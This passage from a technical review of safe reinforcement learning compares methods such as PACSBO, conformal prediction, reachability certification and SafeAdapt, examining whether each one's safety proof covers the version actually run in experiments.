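*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) kept the norm and estimated it from the measurements. The norm of the Gaussian process's mean is usually too low, since the mean is smooth wherever there are no data. The algorithm therefore generates thousands of random functions that fit the measurements and calculates the norm of each. In an example with a true norm of 1, the estimate had to be at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

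Tokmak and colleagues prove that their estimate of the norm is high enough with probability $1-\delta$, provided that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of infinitely many such random functions. They acknowledge that some functions violate this condition, especially functions with a very large norm when there are few measurements. They leave a safety proof for the algorithm to future work.

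*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives a safety guarantee under a different assumption. Its algorithm draws 1,000 random functions that fit the data, sorts their norms and uses a value near the top as the bound on the true function's norm. With the paper's experimental settings, it may discard nearly 80 of the largest norms. The proof assumes that the true function's norm is another draw from the same distribution, and guarantees with 99% confidence that all trials are safe with a probability of at least $0.9 \cdot 0.99$, or about 89%. This permits far more failures than the 1% in Fiedler and colleagues' experiments.

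In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low only twice. But the experimenters had built those functions in much the same way as the algorithm builds its random ones, so the test is a weak check of the assumption. Tokmak and colleagues admit that the assumption amounts to a prior belief about the unknown function.

Some belief of this kind is unavoidable, because a finite set of measurements cannot by itself put an upper limit on the norm. Adding a narrow spike between two measurements does not change how well the function fits them, and the narrower the spike, the larger the norm.

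Practical results, including those for neural network policies, are better than this suggests. Tokmak and colleagues trained policies for six simulated control tasks and then changed the simulations, for example by adding wind to a lunar lander. They kept each network fixed and tuned only a constant correction to its actions, consisting of one to eight numbers. Their method improved the reward on all six tasks and stayed safe. SafeOpt frequently violated the safety limit when they guessed a low norm, and mostly explored too cautiously or stopped early when they guessed a high one. Part of the improvement came from estimating the norm separately for small regions, because a function is often steepest in the unsafe areas that the algorithm never enters.

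### What calibration requires

SOOPER's proof simply assumes that the model of the dynamics is calibrated. To state this condition exactly, let $f_i(s,a)$ be the $i$-th variable of the true next state, and let $\mu_{n,i}$ and $\sigma_{n,i}$ be the model's prediction and uncertainty for it in episode $n$. The model is calibrated if

$$\Pr\Big[\,|f_i(s,a) - \mu_{n,i}(s,a)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_{n,i}(s,a)\ \text{ for all } s, a, i, n\,\Big] \ge 1-\delta$$

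This is the condition that Fiedler and colleagues state for SafeOpt, applied to a model of the dynamics. A single miss anywhere breaks it.

In statistics, "calibrated" often means something much weaker than the condition the proofs need. A model whose 95% intervals contain the truth in 95% of test cases is calibrated in that sense, even if every miss occurs near a dangerous state. A model can therefore score well on average on test data and still fail the proofs' condition completely.

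### Why an ensemble's spread is not a bound

The networks in an ensemble usually have the same structure and learn from the same or overlapping data. They differ mainly in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the examples. The spread of their predictions shows how much these differences affect the prediction, but it does not include any error that all the networks share.

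Suppose a car has only driven slowly, when its tyres grip well, and five networks predict how far it will drift sideways in a fast turn. Their predictions are 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62 metres. The standard deviation is about 0.015, so with $\beta = 2$ the interval runs from 0.57 to 0.63. But the tyres start to slip at that speed, and the car drifts 0.90 metres, about 20 standard deviations from the mean prediction. The predictions were close together because all five networks continued the trend from slow driving, and none had data on slipping.

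One could set $\beta$ to 20, but this would also make the intervals ten times as wide near the data, where they were already wide enough. If the networks agreed exactly, no value of $\beta$ would be large enough. A Gaussian process with a typical kernel is less prone to this problem because its standard deviation grows with distance from the data, regardless of the measured values. Its intervals can still be wrong, but only if the true function is more irregular than the assumed norm allows.

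In the experiments described earlier, accounting for disagreement among an ensemble's networks kept costs lower on SBSRL's race car but made little difference on Eysenbach and colleagues' continuous control tasks.

Neither result measures calibration, which would require comparing the intervals with the true next states, including states that the agent has not visited. Staying within a cost budget is an easier test, since an interval can miss the true next state without the cost exceeding the limit. The race car had no violations in 225 episodes across its three runs. If the episodes were independent and equally risky, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate would still be 1.3%. That figure applies only to policies that the ensemble had already approved.

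### The Lipschitz constant of a network

A network's Lipschitz constant, unlike the world's, can be bounded by calculation. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a certain factor. Common activation functions don't stretch differences further. The product of the factors is therefore a valid Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

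This product is usually far too large. The network's slope can reach it only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. If three layers each stretch by up to 5, the bound is 125, but the steepest actual slope might be 3.

In the example with one state variable, the Lyapunov test used a policy with a constant of 1 and required a safety margin of 0.04 on a grid with $\tau = 0.01$. With a constant of 125, $L_\Delta$ rises from 4 to $1.5 \cdot 126 + 1 = 190$, and the margin becomes 1.9. The largest drop in height in the example is 0.5, so no state would pass. To bring the margin back to 0.04, the grid would have to be 47.5 times as fine, which with four state variables means about five million times as many cells. Engineers can use tighter calculations or train the network to have smaller factors, but tighter calculations require a lot of computation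 for large networks, and small factors limit what the network can learn.

Limiting a policy network's Lipschitz constant also limits the real controller's behaviour, because the network is the controller. A dynamics model or safety critic is only an estimate, so limiting its constant does not limit the real dynamics or risk. For example, a critic that predicts the same risk in every state has a Lipschitz constant of 0, even if some of those states are next to a cliff.

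### Correcting a network with fresh tests

Instead of assuming that a network's errors are small, one can measure them. *Conformal prediction* does this for any model, however poor. Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, describe the basic procedure. Take $K$ fresh examples, calculate the model's error on each and sort the errors. For an allowed miss rate $\alpha$, the margin of error is the one with rank

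$$r = \lceil (K+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If the next example comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it falls within the margin with at least 95% probability. This requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the examples carries no information. The margin is valid even if the model is bad, but it will be wide.

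In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) correct a learned safety value with cautious estimates from a planner. Their network estimates the worst future margin under the best possible control, over a horizon of about a second. It learns from the equation that the exact value must satisfy and from the planner's estimates. From each sampled state, the planner tries 100 variations on a sequence of controls, keeps the best and repeats this ten times. The worst margin along the best path is a cautious label because the sequence achieves that margin in the simulation and a better one may exist. Simulating in discrete time steps can still introduce small errors. At the end of training, the loss multiplies the penalty for wrongly marking a state as safe by 100.

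The network can still be wrong, so Feng and colleagues raise the threshold for safety from 0 to a value $\delta$. They simulate the learned policy to choose $\delta$ so that at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states with a learned value above $\delta$ are unsafe. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.1% and allow a probability of $10^{-16}$ that an unlucky sample invalidates the result. The table shows how much of the state space remains certified.

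| System | State variables | Certified without the planner's labels | Certified with them | Training time with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone moving vertically | 2, plus a fixed engine setting | 0% | 24.62% | 0.1 hours |
| Small racing car | 7 | 0% | 76.08% | 5 hours |
| Drone avoiding a cylinder | 13 | 71.26% | 93.69% | 3 hours |
| Larger test system | 40 | 38.21% | 97.14% | 2.8 hours |

For the vertical drone, an exact grid calculation put the true safe set at 26.22%, so the correction lost little. The network trained without the planner had marked far too many states as safe. The correction removed all of them, which showed that the network was bad.

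The experimenters then used the racing car's safety value to adjust the actions of another controller. On its own, that controller left the track in all 30 test runs, after 36 metres on average. With the adjustment, the car had no collisions in 30 runs of 25 seconds and covered 187 metres on average.

The method works at a much larger scale than grids, which can handle only five or six variables, and its statistical claim applies to the trained network itself. But it needs known dynamics, because it simulates thousands of attempts, including the ones that fail.

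### When the agent chooses the states

A test on random states supports only a claim about states drawn in the same way. Suppose an engineer draws 4,603 states from a certified region, simulates the policy from each and sees no failure. If 0.1% or more of the region were unsafe, the chance of this would be at most

$$0.999^{4603} \approx 0.01$$

The engineer can therefore claim with 99% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of states drawn this way are unsafe. At Feng and colleagues' much stricter confidence level, the same 0.1% bound would require about 36,800 states without a failure.

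Even if an agent draws its starting states in the same way, with a 0.1% risk per start, the chance of at least one unsafe state over 1,000 independent starts could be as high as 63%.

An exploring agent, however, does not draw states the way the test does. Suppose the unsafe 0.1% all lie in one corner of the region. Random draws land there once in 1,000 times, but an agent that looks for uncertain states might start 10% of its episodes there. In general, if the agent is at most $k$ times as likely as the test to pick any given state, its failure rate is at most $k\epsilon$. With $k = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is 10%. Seeking reward can have the same effect, because an action wrongly marked as safe may also have the highest reward.

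*Adaptive conformal prediction* addresses changing data by adjusting the margin as the agent moves. Zhou and colleagues use the update

$$\alpha_{k+1} = \alpha_k + \eta\,(\alpha^* - e_k)$$

where $\alpha^*$ is the target miss rate, $\eta$ is a learning rate, and $e_k$ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. A lower $\alpha_k$ means a wider margin. With $\alpha^* = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha$ by 0.0095 and each hit raises it by 0.0005. It takes 19 hits to make up for one miss, which is exactly a miss rate of 5%.

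Adding up the updates over $K$ steps shows what this ensures without exchangeability:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k = \alpha^* + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{K+1}}{\eta K}$$

If the algorithm makes the margin infinite whenever $\alpha_k$ reaches zero, $\alpha$ can never fall below $-\eta$. With $\alpha_1 = 0.05$, this means that at most 7% of the predictions in a 300-step episode can miss, whatever states the agent visits. But that still allows 21 misses, which could all come together at the most dangerous moment. The margin also widens only after a miss, which is too late if that miss caused a crash.

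Zhou and colleagues apply the conformal margin of error to a *control barrier function*, a measure of safety that may shrink by only a limited fraction per step. Suppose its value is 0.4 and may fall by at most half, so the next value must be at least 0.2. If the model predicts 0.35 and the margin of error is 0.1, the worst case is 0.25 and the action passes. If larger prediction errors then widen the margin to 0.2, the worst case is 0.15 and the same action fails. Because the barrier forces the agent to slow down before it reaches the edge of the safe set, a single error larger than the margin does not necessarily cause a safety violation.

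The experiments tested the method on a simulated point robot with an obstacle and on a pendulum. Each of three model types completed ten learning runs of 50 episodes per task without a violation, while a version without the conformal margin was unsafe on both tasks. The models were Gaussian processes and approximations to them, so the experiments don't show how the method works with a deep network. The safety theorem gives a probability for each step, which follows from exchangeability, but the adaptive update ensures only the long-run average.

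### Certificates on the weights

Another group of methods certifies the policy network itself. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) studied policies whose weights are random. The weights typically follow Gaussian distributions, which are unbounded, so there is always a small chance of an extreme action. Their method looks for a margin $\epsilon$ such that the policy is safe whenever each weight lies within $[\mu_i - \epsilon, \mu_i + \epsilon]$, where $\mu_i$ is that weight's mean.

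To prove that every policy with weights in the box is safe, the method trains a second network to mark out a set of states. The set must contain all starting states and no unsafe ones, and no policy in the box may lead out of the set. A constraint solver checks these conditions. If it finds a counterexample, the method adds it to the training data and tries again. Once the check succeeds, every policy in the box is guaranteed to stay safe forever. The agent can then explore by drawing weights only from the box, and after each training update the algorithm moves the mean weights back into it. However, the solver needs the exact dynamics, so the method doesn't help an agent that still has to learn them.

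*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, April 2026) needs less information about the dynamics. An engineer labels every action that might lead directly to an unsafe state, and each state must have at least one unlabelled action. The method starts with a policy that is safe on one task and calculates how far the policy's weights can move before the policy might choose a labelled action.

Checking which action ranks highest is awkward for an optimiser, so the method uses the total probability that the network gives to the safe actions. If a state has $M$ safe actions and their total exceeds $M/(M+1)$, the top-ranked action must be safe. With three safe actions, for example, the threshold is 75%. Above it, at least one safe action has more than 25%, and the unsafe actions together have less than 25%.

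The algorithm passes the whole box of weights through the network as intervals. If a weight is between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, their product is between 1.8 and 2.2, and the next layer starts from that interval. The algorithm makes the box as large as it can while the lower limit on the safe probability stays above the threshold in every relevant state. During training on a new task, it clips each weight back into the box after every update. The intervals get looser with each layer, so the box may be very small for a deep network.

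Anisimov and colleagues tested this on grid worlds of up to 8 by 8 cells. In one, an agent had to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and the holes then moved. On a 4 by 4 lake, ordinary training on the new layout produced policies that were still safe on the old one in 10% of cases. The figure was 60% for a standard method that discourages changes to important weights, and 100% for SafeAdapt. All three methods solved the new layout every time. On the 8 by 8 lake, SafeAdapt did slightly worse on the new layout.

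The guarantee covers only the old task, so the agent may still fall into the new holes while it learns. It also assumes that the agent always takes its top-ranked action, whereas the training algorithm samples actions at random. The proof requires a finite list of states, so it doesn't yet apply to a robot with continuous positions.

### What is proved, and for which version

The table sorts the main methods by whether a proof covers the version that people actually ran.

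| Basis | Method | What the proof depends on, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for the version that ran | SafeOpt with a computed $\beta$ (Fiedler and colleagues) | Correct norm bound and Lipschitz constant |
| | LoSBO | Correct Lipschitz constant and noise limit |
| | SafeOpt with an estimated norm (Tokmak and colleagues, 2025) | True norm is typical of the random functions |
| | Corrected safety value (Feng and colleagues) | Known dynamics, and states drawn as in the test |
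| | Safe weight sets (Lechner and colleagues) | Known dynamics |
| | SafeAdapt (Anisimov and colleagues) | Finite states, correct labels and top-ranked actions |
| Proved for an idealised version | SafeOpt on the drone, SafeMDP, Lyapunov level sets | Experiments used a fixed $\beta$ |
| | ActSafe and SBSRL with Gaussian processes | A few simulations replaced the worst case |
| | SOOPER | Assumes a calibrated model and a very large penalty weight |
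| | Adaptive conformal margins (Zhou and colleagues) | Per-step probability requires exchangeability |
| | JointSAC | Theorem covers finite tables, not networks |
| Supported by experiment only | ActSafe with images, SBSRL with ensembles | No proof that disagreement bounds the error |
| | Recovery RL | Tuned threshold on a learned risk estimate |
| | PACSBO (Tokmak and colleagues, 2024) | Proof covers the norm estimate, not safety |

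The neural network methods whose proofs cover the version that was actually run all take their information about danger from outside the network, through known dynamics or an engineer's labels. None of them relies on a network's estimate of its error in unchecked states.
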